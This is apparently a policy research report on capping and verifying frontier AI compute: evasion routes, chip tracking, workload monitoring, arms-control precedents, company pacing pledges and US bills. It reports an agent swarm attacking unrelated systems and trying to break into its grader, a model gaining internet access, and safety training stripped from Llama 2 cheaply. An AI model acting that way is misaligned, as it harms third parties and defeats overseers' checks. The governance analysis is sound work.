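The dependence on scale may help less than that, because the evidence ends in 2023 and a cap on each run doesn't limit the total amount of computing. Fifty million H100-equivalents could do more than 600,000 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP a year, and researchers who could no longer build larger models would have a strong reason to use those runs to improve small ones. So the dependence on scale might keep a cap effective for several more years, but it would still be necessary to lower the cap or restrict research.

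### What a training cap misses

A developer can also improve a model's results without a larger training run by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that current thresholds don't count the compute used to run models.

If running compute can substitute evenly for training compute, a model trained with a hundredth of the compute needs a hundred times as much computation per task to perform as well. A company that could have run 1.7 million superhuman copies could then run only 17,000. The cap would therefore limit the number of copies, but only while chips stayed scarce. If computing capacity grew 2.5-fold a year, it would make up the factor of 100 in five years. However, extra running compute probably stops compensating for less training well before a weak model becomes superhuman, since there are presumably problems the model can't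 solve however long it reasons.

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a measure that adds the logarithms of training and running compute, each with its own weight. This would be a better guide to ability than training compute alone, but it would be awkward to base a law on. Training compute is fixed for a given model, but running compute varies with use, since the same model can spend a second on one question and a day on the next. A regulator would have to supervise how people use the model or limit the chips available to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that training and running may come to look more alike on a chip, which would make a rule for only one of them harder to apply.

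A second gap is further training of existing models. Many of the 50 to 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP in mid-2025 have public weights, and no treaty can recall those files. Small changes cost very little. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. Adding new abilities usually takes more compute, and the MIRI draft tries to prevent this with a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model V3. Scher and colleagues estimate roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V3, so the extra training was probably well above that limit. But like the main cap, which starts ten times higher, this limit becomes less effective as training methods improve.

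Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The small model gains some of the stronger one's ability, but its training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the stronger one. A cap that lets people keep running today's best models therefore lets developers distill from them. If each token took about as much compute to generate as it does with GPT-5, generating the 1.8 trillion tokens for a run at the cap would take about 2 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP, up to as much as the run itself. The MIRI draft partly closes this gap, because it counts data generation as a training method and inspectors could refuse to allow it in runs above 10²² FLOP. Miotti closes it more completely by banning the stronger models, but that would take away models that many millions of people use.

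Finally, a developer could divide one large run among many small sites. The run would still be illegal, because the cap applies to the total, but each site could look legal. Eight unmonitored groups of 16 H100s, about $4 million worth of chips, could together reach 10²⁴ FLOP in three months if they worked as efficiently as a single cluster. Slow connections between sites make this harder, so the MIRI draft bans research into overcoming them. It also treats chips that work together as one cluster wherever they are. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 4,000 such groups and $2 billion worth of chips, and would be much harder to hide. If methods kept improving threefold a year, about 150 groups could match it three years later.

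## Checking that a compute cap is kept

Governments will accept a compute cap only if they can tell whether others are keeping it. Verification requires finding out how many AI chips exist, where they are, what they are used for, and whether anyone is doing forbidden research elsewhere. Counting and locating the chips comes first, because even a perfect record of what happens inside declared data centres is of little use if a tenth of the world's chips are somewhere else.

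Three designs cover most of this subject. The MIRI draft has articles on each question. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a deal called Plan A, under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how states could check rules on large-scale AI and how much of the necessary technology exists, but proposes no particular limit.

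### Counting the chips

AI chips are easiest to count at the factory. Under the MIRI draft, inspectors would follow each new chip from the production of its logic die and memory through packaging and sale to installation in a declared data centre. A factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Inspectors could also compare chip and memory records, since each type of chip contains a known number of memory stacks. This monitoring looks feasible because Nvidia's chips come from so few factories, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has a growing supply chain of its own.

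Chips that companies have already sold are harder to count. The draft gives each country 120 days to register every group of chips above the 16-H100 limit, with its location, serial numbers and network connections. It then requires an update at least every 90 days. Owners must give two weeks' notice before moving chips. A broken chip counts as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction, so nobody can write chips off as scrap and keep them. Governments would build the register from sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with the technicians who build data centres.

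Nobody has such a register today, and public estimates of chip sales can be wrong by a factor of 1.5. US export controls are a weaker system, and *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers evaded them to bring over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If each chip was about as powerful as an H100, that is roughly 2% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025.

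Investigators can trace some of these chips afterwards. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to identify likely routes, including purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* (Unemployment Labs) reports that six Chinese models released since April 2026 have numerical patterns in their weights that match Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States doesn't allow Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns show which chips created the weights, and they suggest but don't prove that the same kind of chip did the training. This method works only if a developer publishes its weights, which a secret project would not do.

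### How exact the count must be

Suppose a register at the end of 2025 had covered 99% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by then. The missing 1% would be equivalent to 200,000 H100s. Running at 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each, they could do 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit for one training run, in about 3.5 hours, and 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs today, in about 145 days.

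By the end of this month, chip makers will have sold about 50 million H100-equivalents. A register that missed 1% of them would miss 500,000, which could do 10²⁴ FLOP in 1.4 hours and 10²⁷ FLOP in 58 days. The missing 1% grows as more chips are sold, so a register that stays 99% complete gives less protection every year.

The same calculation shows how many missing chips a cap can tolerate. If no one is to reach 10²⁴ FLOP within a year, the number of missing chips can't exceed

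10²⁴ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 80.

That is fewer than two chips in every million, and no count of 50 million objects is that accurate. Inspectors could rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP even if they lost track of 80,000 chips, or 0.16% of the total. Counting that accurately is difficult but conceivable for expensive goods with serial numbers.

These figures assume the worst case, in which one cheater holds all the missing chips and runs them together. In practice, many would be broken, or scattered among owners who had neglected to register them. The register can therefore be less exact if inspectors have another way to find large groups of chips.

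Rules that slow AI development can work with larger measurement errors than rules that cap it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every hour of chip time and what it was for, so that auditors can check whether a company has moved chips from research to serving customers. Dean and Larsen think strict auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. In their example, a company cuts the share of its compute that goes to improving AI from 66% to 20%, and a 6% error would not hide a cut that large. But 6% of the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is about 100,000, enough to break the MIRI cap in seven hours.

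Plan A also appears to allow a fairly large gap. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), a brief summary, gives a target of tracking 98.5% of chips, which would leave 750,000 untracked today. Plan A can tolerate this gap better than the MIRI draft can because it lets monitored companies keep improving their models slowly, so a hidden project with few chips would have to catch up with models that are still improving. Under a complete halt, a hidden project that made any progress would eventually take the lead. But Plan A also makes all AI research public, which would give a hidden project the best methods. Untracked chips are therefore less dangerous under Plan A if a hidden project mainly lacks computing power, and possibly more dangerous if it mainly lacks ideas.

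### Finding undeclared chips

A large data centre is hard to hide because of its size and power consumption. The last column of the table gives the judgment of Scher and colleagues. The electricity figures assume H100 servers and leave out cooling.

| H100s in one place | Electricity | Time to do 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to do 10²⁷ FLOP | Could others find it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 130 megawatts | 7 hours | 10 months | Yes, easily |
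| 10,000 | 13 megawatts | 3 days | 8 years | Probably |
| 1,000 | 1.3 megawatts | 1 month | 80 years | Unclear |
| 100 | 0.13 megawatts | 10 months | 800 years | Difficult below this size |

A hidden site small enough to escape notice could break a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, but it is too small to match today's largest training runs. Better training methods will narrow that gap. With today's methods, a site with 10,000 chips would need eight years to match one of those runs. If methods improve threefold a year, it could do so in under a year by the end of 2028.

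The most thorough study of verification technology, by Baker and colleagues, covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s working for two months do about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times what the MIRI draft allows. The study therefore doesn't cover the smallest violations of that cap, which is the strictest proposed.

Countries already use satellites and spies, which don't require the consent of the country being watched. Inspections do, but they need little new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that inspectors with access to data centres could immediately start counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure that none are removed. The MIRI draft would let large data centres stay where they are under their present owners. Smaller groups of chips might have to move into a shared building,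 where their owners could use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The draft also lets a country request a challenge inspection if it suspects another of hiding something.

Chips could also report where they are. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a signed message from a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers within a thousandth of a second must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Nvidia plans to require location checks from companies outside the United States that rent out its chips, but hasn't given a start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The article cites the research centre CSET, which assessed such methods in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), as saying they are accurate to about 20 miles at best.

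That is usually enough to tell which country a chip is in, which is what export controls require, but not whether it is in a declared data centre or an undeclared one across town. Owners of older chips can also decline to install the software.

### What the chips are doing

Under the MIRI draft, declared data centres could run existing models but not train large new ones, so inspectors would have to tell the two apart. The crudest way is to slow the connections between racks of chips. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates to its weights, while chips that run separate copies mostly exchange text with users. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing cables that carry about 400 gigabytes a second with ones that carry 100 megabytes, or using devices on the cables to check that traffic stays below 100 kilobytes a second.

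For a model with a trillion weights, sending a full update at one byte per weight takes 2.5 seconds over the fast cable, nearly three hours over the slower one, and almost four months at 100 kilobytes a second. Limiting connection speeds in this way would cripple ordinary training at little expense. It would be less effective against training methods that send smaller updates less often, which is one reason the MIRI draft bans research on them.

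A second approach is to measure electricity. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing into an AI chip, using a coil that inspectors could fit from outside. A program learned what the current looks like when the chip is idle or running a model, then flagged anything else. It flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of forbidden training, including training disguised in five ways. When the chip alternated between training and permitted work, the program caught all 188 episodes, typically within three seconds. The method needs no examples of cheating, which is useful because nobody can list every way to cheat. But it needs a recording that contains only permitted work. If the operator secretly trained a model during that recording, the program could miss later training without any sign that something was wrong.

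Recomputation is more precise. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting a device called a network tap on every data cable into and out of a data centre. Each tap computes a hash of the data, a short code that doesn't reveal the data but would change if anyone altered it. Inspectors keep the hashes and the operator keeps the data. Later, inspectors pick some jobs at random, and the operator has to produce the original data for those jobs. A secure facility checks the data against the hashes and reruns the jobs to see whether the declared model produced the results.

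Inspectors need to rerun only a small fraction of the declared jobs. If they check one job in 10,000 at random and an operator falsifies 50,000 jobs, the operator's chance of escaping detection is (1 − 1/10,000)^50,000, or about 0.7%. These checks miss work that never sends anything through a tapped cable, so inspectors also need to know that the declared jobs account for all of the chips' time. Electricity measurements could help with that.

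Security features inside the chips could reveal the most about what the chips are doing. They are also the hardest to trust, because the chip's designer or the designer's government might have built in a way around them. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could withstand attacks by a capable state, and that weaker versions could be developed in months. They think adding such features to chips already in use might take one to two years.

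None of the precise methods is ready. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot of network taps and recomputation on a single rack of Nvidia chips. According to the description of *Fides*, an open-source test version of such a tap, Amodo rated only four of the roughly 17 engineering tasks as active and most of the others as behind schedule or not started. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until they have been researched and tested much more.

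If governments agreed on a halt today, they would probably have to switch off many data centres. The MIRI draft requires this wherever inspectors can't tell what the chips are doing. David (in Somerville) (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, though he says he is not an expert. Inspectors can easily confirm that a building is drawing no power, but the shutdowns would cut off services that hundreds of millions of people use. Better verification technology would therefore make an agreement much less disruptive, even if the agreement were no stricter. The think tank IFP recommends that industry and government build a fully verifiable data centre to test the methods together.

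*Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) explains that Plan A would first verify that declared chips only run models rather than train them, and would add verified training later. Lui warns against putting nearly all the effort into the first stage. Her concern applies to any cap that permits smaller training runs, such as the one in the MIRI draft, because inspectors would have to measure how much compute each run used.

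Scher and colleagues say that detecting the training of a new model is much easier than making sure an existing one isn't doing forbidden research. This difference matters more now that models speed up AI research, and nobody can tell from an electricity meter whether a model is improving AI or answering legal questions.

### Research and the people who do it

Inspectors can't detect new research ideas by monitoring buildings, so they have to learn about them from people. Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme depend on staff: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence. The other three are features inside chips, network taps, and sensors such as power meters. The methods that depend on staff need the least preparation, and all have precedents. It is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how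 loyal those people are.

If each person on a secret project has a 0.2% chance of exposing it in a given year, a project with 500 staff has a 63% chance of exposure that year, and one with 50 has about a 10% chance. AI makes secret projects harder for inspectors to discover, because a project that can give most of its research to AI agents needs fewer people, and the agents will not defect to another country.

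Whistleblowers also need a safe way to report, especially in a country that treats contact with inspectors as treason. The MIRI draft provides protected channels and rewards. It also lets inspectors detect forbidden research indirectly, since an unapproved technique in the code of a monitored training run would be evidence that someone had been working on it. Plan A instead requires AI companies to publish their research. Keeping research secret is then the violation, so inspectors don't have to judge which ideas are dangerous.

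### Missed violations and false accusations

Verification can fail by missing a violation or by accusing someone innocent. Suppose inspectors test 1,000 sites, of which five are cheating. The test catches 99% of cheaters and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. It will probably flag all five cheaters and about ten honest sites, so about two in three accusations will be false.

Kimpson's current sensor has the same difficulty on a large scale. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on one chip. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips raising alarms at the same time, as would happen during a large training run.

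Using several methods helps, but how much depends on how inspectors combine the results. Suppose each of six independent methods misses half of all violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest sites. If inspectors act when any method raises an alarm, they miss fewer than 2% of violations but flag nearly 6% of honest sites. If they wait until at least two methods raise alarms, they miss about 11% of violations and flag about 0.1% of honest sites. Inspectors could sensibly use the first rule to decide which sites to visit and the second to decide whether to accuse anyone.

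It is optimistic to assume that the six methods are independent. A government that wanted to cheat would try to defeat them all at once, and a climate of fear would silence both whistleblowers and interviewees.

A country that keeps to the cap can't prove it has no hidden data centre. The best it can do is let inspectors look wherever they ask. Baker and colleagues note that inspectors could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. This works only if countries can accept inspections without revealing their secrets.

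### Protecting secrets

A foreign inspector inside a leading AI company could learn how it trains its models, read customers' data or help steal the weights. Many data centres also do work for armies and intelligence agencies. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this conflict between inspection and secrecy the transparency-security tradeoff. Theft would be especially serious with superhuman AI, because the weights could be worth more than everything else in the data centre.

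Hashes avoid much of this conflict because inspectors normally see only the codes. The original data would enter a facility with no outside connection, which would report only whether the check succeeded. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* adds that each side can rely on simple equipment of its own for the steps that protect its interests, so the two sides don't need to find a chip they both trust.

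The secure facility might be unnecessary if companies could use zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a system that lets a company commit to a particular model and then prove that the model produced a given response. Anthropic suggests such proofs could help verify a slowdown. They show which model produced the responses a company declares, but not what else its chips were doing.

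Military sites remain the hardest case. The MIRI draft would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, with more automatic equipment and fewer foreign visitors. Without this concession, armies would probably oppose the agreement. But a government that wanted to hide a forbidden project would put it at such a site. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects even greater political resistance to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

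Inspection that reveals what every large data centre is doing could also help a government spy on its citizens or favour its own companies. Baker and colleagues therefore want to limit inspection to large-scale computing, and to require several parties to approve the use of any device that can also switch chips off.

### Nuclear and chemical inspection

Inspectors have worked in sensitive places before. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could watch the gates of certain factories for thirteen years and X-ray some of the vehicles that left. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, countries had to declare their production facilities, and they declared 97.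 The MIRI draft bases its challenge inspections on the convention's.

The nuclear policy analyst Panda (2026) points out in *Trust, but P(verify)* that these precedents cover two different jobs. The IAEA checks that a country's civilian nuclear programme stays civilian, while arms control inspectors check whether rival states are keeping an agreement about their weapons. A compute cap needs both kinds of check, because most AI chips belong to private companies that do lawful work and the governments that agree to the cap are rivals.

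A cap on compute needs more accurate checks than a cap on missiles does. The 1991 START treaty limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers. A country that secretly kept 1% more would have had 16 extra, which would hardly have changed the balance of power. But a country that hid 1% of the world's AI chips could use them to train a leading model within months.

Nuclear material is also easier to recognise. Plutonium is radioactive, while a chip looks the same whether it is training a forbidden model or running a permitted one. The IAEA assumes that a bomb takes about 8 kilograms of plutonium, and that amount doesn't shrink every year, whereas better methods steadily reduce the number of chips a violation requires. A trained model is also a file that someone can copy to another country in minutes.

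Chemical weapons inspection is closer to AI inspection, because ordinary factories use many of the ingredients of chemical weapons. But making a nerve agent requires particular equipment and can leave residues, whereas an operator can switch a data centre from lawful to unlawful use and back in a day by changing its software.

Negotiators have sometimes dealt with weak verification by narrowing the rule. The 1963 test ban left out underground nuclear explosions because they were too hard to detect. A compute agreement could start by covering only sites with more than 10,000 chips, which intelligence agencies can probably find, and lower the limit as inspection improves. Smaller sites could still be used to violate a strict cap, but governments would have good reason to believe that nobody was secretly running a much larger project.

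Panda thinks politics has held back nuclear verification more than technology has, and expects the same for AI. He still recommends doing the technical work before an agreement looks likely. In 1974, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting the size of underground nuclear tests, but it didn't take effect until 1990, after they had agreed on how to measure the explosions. In 1988, scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. American and Chinese engineers could do something similar with a rack of chips.

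## What companies and single governments can do alone

No international agreement limits AI development yet, and one could take years to negotiate. Until one is in place, only companies' own decisions and the laws of single countries can slow development. Most recent proposals use the term "pacing" for deliberately slowing the growth of frontier capabilities without stopping it.

### The September pledges

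In January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought a slowdown was impossible because autocracies would carry on without the democracies (Puel 2026, *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*). By 12 September he had changed his mind. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI had begun improving drastically faster around the summer, mainly because it now helps to build its successors. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to break into the program that graded them. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

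He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show researchers how dangerous ones go wrong. Today's models can show them, and he believes an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, lasting access like that of its employees, so that they can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its promises. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
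2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need their governments' help, because some of this coordination is legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI backed the essay the same day. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman called the evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. In July, over 1,000 of the companies' employees had asked for something similar in an open letter on pacing.

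On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary promise of internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Audits don't slow AI development by themselves, but they could make a later limit on its speed easier to enforce.

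### What the companies have actually slowed

OpenAI has paused work for longer than any of its rivals is known to have, though mostly in response to problems. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers intend. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November, so customers waited only a few weeks longer for a new model.

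In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI says it now runs frontier training without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the barriers for weaknesses. A central system can cut off a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. A model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release. These changes make stopping much easier, but OpenAI's own managers still decide when to stop.

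Anthropic announced two delays on 30 November. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has begun working with embedded evaluators and is taking further steps by itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. It has also postponed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

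Both delays are small. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) that if Anthropic kept the 14-day wait throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive about two weeks later and Top-Expert-Dominating AI about four weeks later. The six-week delay in pre-training gains only two or three days, perhaps slightly more, because research continues in the meantime. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow the start of runaway self-improvement. Even if each 14-day wait delayed everything by its full length, the six waits would add only twelve weeks.

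Investors evidently didn't expect the delays to cost much. Anthropic's shares, which are now publicly traded, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. But The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei said the company could lengthen the delays over time.

Other decisions went the opposite way. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited this in November when it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" in a statement. Companies have also kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, OpenAI followed within about a week, and on 18 November Google released its fourth model in seven weeks. Fable 5.2 beat the previous record on the Epoch Capabilities Index by five points, about four months' progress at the average rate since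 September 2024. No slowdown is visible yet, but companies trained these models partly before the pledges, so the releases don't prove that the pledges were empty.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should set its own pace. When he wrote, Anthropic was leading the race, preparing to sell shares, and advertising a possible market of $30 trillion.

### Why a company hesitates to slow down alone

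A simple example shows the difficulty. Suppose two companies share a market worth 12. If they go at the same speed, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 2. Each company that races also causes an expected loss of 3 to both companies, through accidents and lost public trust. One company's result then depends on both choices:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 6 | −1 |
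| Company races | 7 | 0 |

A company gets 1 more by racing than by slowing, whether or not its rival races. The rival faces the same choice, so both race and get 0, although each would get 6 if both slowed. A company that promises to stop regardless of what others do risks the −1 in the table, which is a plausible reason to abandon the promise.

A penalty of more than 1 for racing would make slowing the better choice in both columns. So would an increase in the racing company's own loss from an accident from 3 to more than 4. OpenAI may have moved in that direction this year. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and the cancelled release set it back weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not slow a company down at all. But this gives a company a reason to avoid only the failures it expects to suffer from itself.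 Most of the harm from a disaster would fall on people outside the companies, whom the table leaves out.

Companies also make this choice repeatedly. If each can see what the other does, a company that breaks a joint slowdown gains 1 in the first round, then loses 6 in every later round because its rival races too. Embedded evaluators could make such a deal possible by revealing a breach early. The deal fails if one round of racing gives a company a lead that nobody can close, and many people expect self-improving AI to create such a lead.

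### What one government can do

A government can impose the penalty that the companies can't impose on each other. The delay estimates below are uncertain and come from the AI Futures Project, which supports pacing.

| Measure | What it slows | Estimated delay | Where the activity could go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before training | New large models | Unknown | Other countries, or runs just below the threshold |
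| Cap on the share of compute for capabilities research | Experiments and training | About a year, for a 15% cap | Chips that auditors don't know about |
| 60- to 90-day wait before a new model may do AI research | AI's help with AI research | 2 months to a Superhuman AI Researcher, 3.5 to 5 months to Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Older models, or many small upgrades |
| Liability for harm | Risky releases | Unknown | Private use inside the company |
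| Reporting duties | Almost nothing directly | Close to none | Little reason to move |
| Export controls on chips | Developers in other countries | Unknown | Smuggling, rented chips abroad, foreign chip makers |
| Refusing data centres | New computing capacity from about 2028 | Unknown | Other towns, states and countries |

Requiring *approval before training* is the most direct measure, because a regulator can refuse a training run before the model exists. The delay it causes depends on how long approval takes and how often the regulator refuses. Amodei now says the government should be able to block training and internal use as well as releases. Lifland agrees, but warns that officials will have to make disputed judgments, because nobody can yet measure the risk well.

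*Limits on compute.* Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making AI more capable. Lowering that share from the 66% in their example to 15% would cut research compute by a factor of 4.4. A company whose total compute grew fourfold a year would regain its earlier research compute in about 13 months, and one growing 2.5-fold a year in about 19 months. This fits their estimate of a year's delay. A fixed cap sets research compute back once and then lets it grow as fast as before, so the government would have to keep lowering the cap to keep slowing research.

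Amodei proposes a legally required waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The estimated delay assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement, however small. If it covered only large improvements, a company could keep making small upgrades to an old model without waiting.

*Liability.* Amodei wants ordinary liability to remain alongside any new law, so that a company that obeys the new law can still be sued for carelessness. Mowshowitz (*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) agrees, and both think liability alone is not enough. A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the threat of lawsuits has little extra effect once the possible damage exceeds the company's value.

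*Reporting duties.* In June, a member of the US House introduced a bill that would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Reporting does not itself slow development, but other rules depend on it. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that even a waiting period requires audited accounts of how a company uses its chips, because the company could otherwise use its new model on unmonitored chips.

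*Export controls* slow rivals abroad, which makes slowing down at home less risky. Amodei supports three bills that would tighten them. But smuggling weakens the controls. An estimated 450,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. If each was about as powerful as an H100, together they equal roughly a fifth of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to China.

*Data centres.* On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures that would restrict construction, by CNBC's count. Capital B reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution, so a developer that solved those problems might still get a permit. A large site takes about two years to build, so refusals now would hardly affect computing capacity before late 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher before then,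 in 2027.

### Rival designs for the United States

In August, the AI Futures Project published its own plan, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It offers four options, and the group thinks the government could start almost immediately. The simplest option is a temporary halt to all improvement of frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.

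Under the next option, companies would have to use at least a set share of their compute to serve customers and another for safety research, for example 70% and 25%. That would leave only 5% for everything else, so this version is much stricter than a 15% cap. Companies would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety research. This would give them little reason to pass off valuable capabilities research as safety work, so auditors would not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

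Another option is to let companies use a model for AI research only after some time, perhaps nine months, has passed since it finished training. Researchers today would then have to use models about as old as Claude Opus 4.6, which had a time horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 40 hours for the best current models. The delay would also give people more time to examine a model before it could sabotage research or shape its successor.

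Lifland and colleagues consider the last option ideal if a government could run it well. Independent assessors would estimate how much risk each company creates, and the government would set a maximum. Lifland and colleagues give the example of keeping existential risk below 1% a month. A steady 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, so this limit is less cautious than it sounds. It would also be hard to enforce, since assessors could easily disagree by a factor of ten.

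Congress is considering a much milder measure, the FRONTIER Act, which representatives of both parties introduced on 23 July. It is the main bill on advanced AI, and would require independent audits, incident reports and risk assessments, with more duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). None of the duties its sponsors list would limit how fast a company may improve its models.

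Anthropic then circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, as Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it.

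| Proposal | Who decides | On what evidence | What it could require or block |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The government | Audits of compute use, tests of capabilities | Limits on research and training, even of unreleased models |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal authorities, with licensed evaluators | Independent audits, incident reports | Audits, risk assessments and disclosure |
| Anthropic's October draft | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The department's own case against the model | Release or use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
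| Amodei's November principles | A government agency | Company assessments, outside tests, embedded evaluators | Training, internal use or release that poses an unacceptable risk |

Safety advocates heavily criticised Anthropic's draft. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that evaluators would need no licence, and AI companies could choose the least demanding one. The court would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft requires it to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, such as California's SB 53. Anthropic's would also stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security,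 escaped models and automated AI research.

Anthropic promised to revise the part on state laws. Amodei goes further in his November essay, saying that states should be free to exceed federal rules in most areas. He would also let the government act on an "unacceptable" risk, a much lower bar than an imminent catastrophe. But these are principles for a law, and the October draft was weak because of details in its legal text.

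No such law is close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Bills that haven't passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with the present Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. On 19 November, Trump told foreign leaders that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

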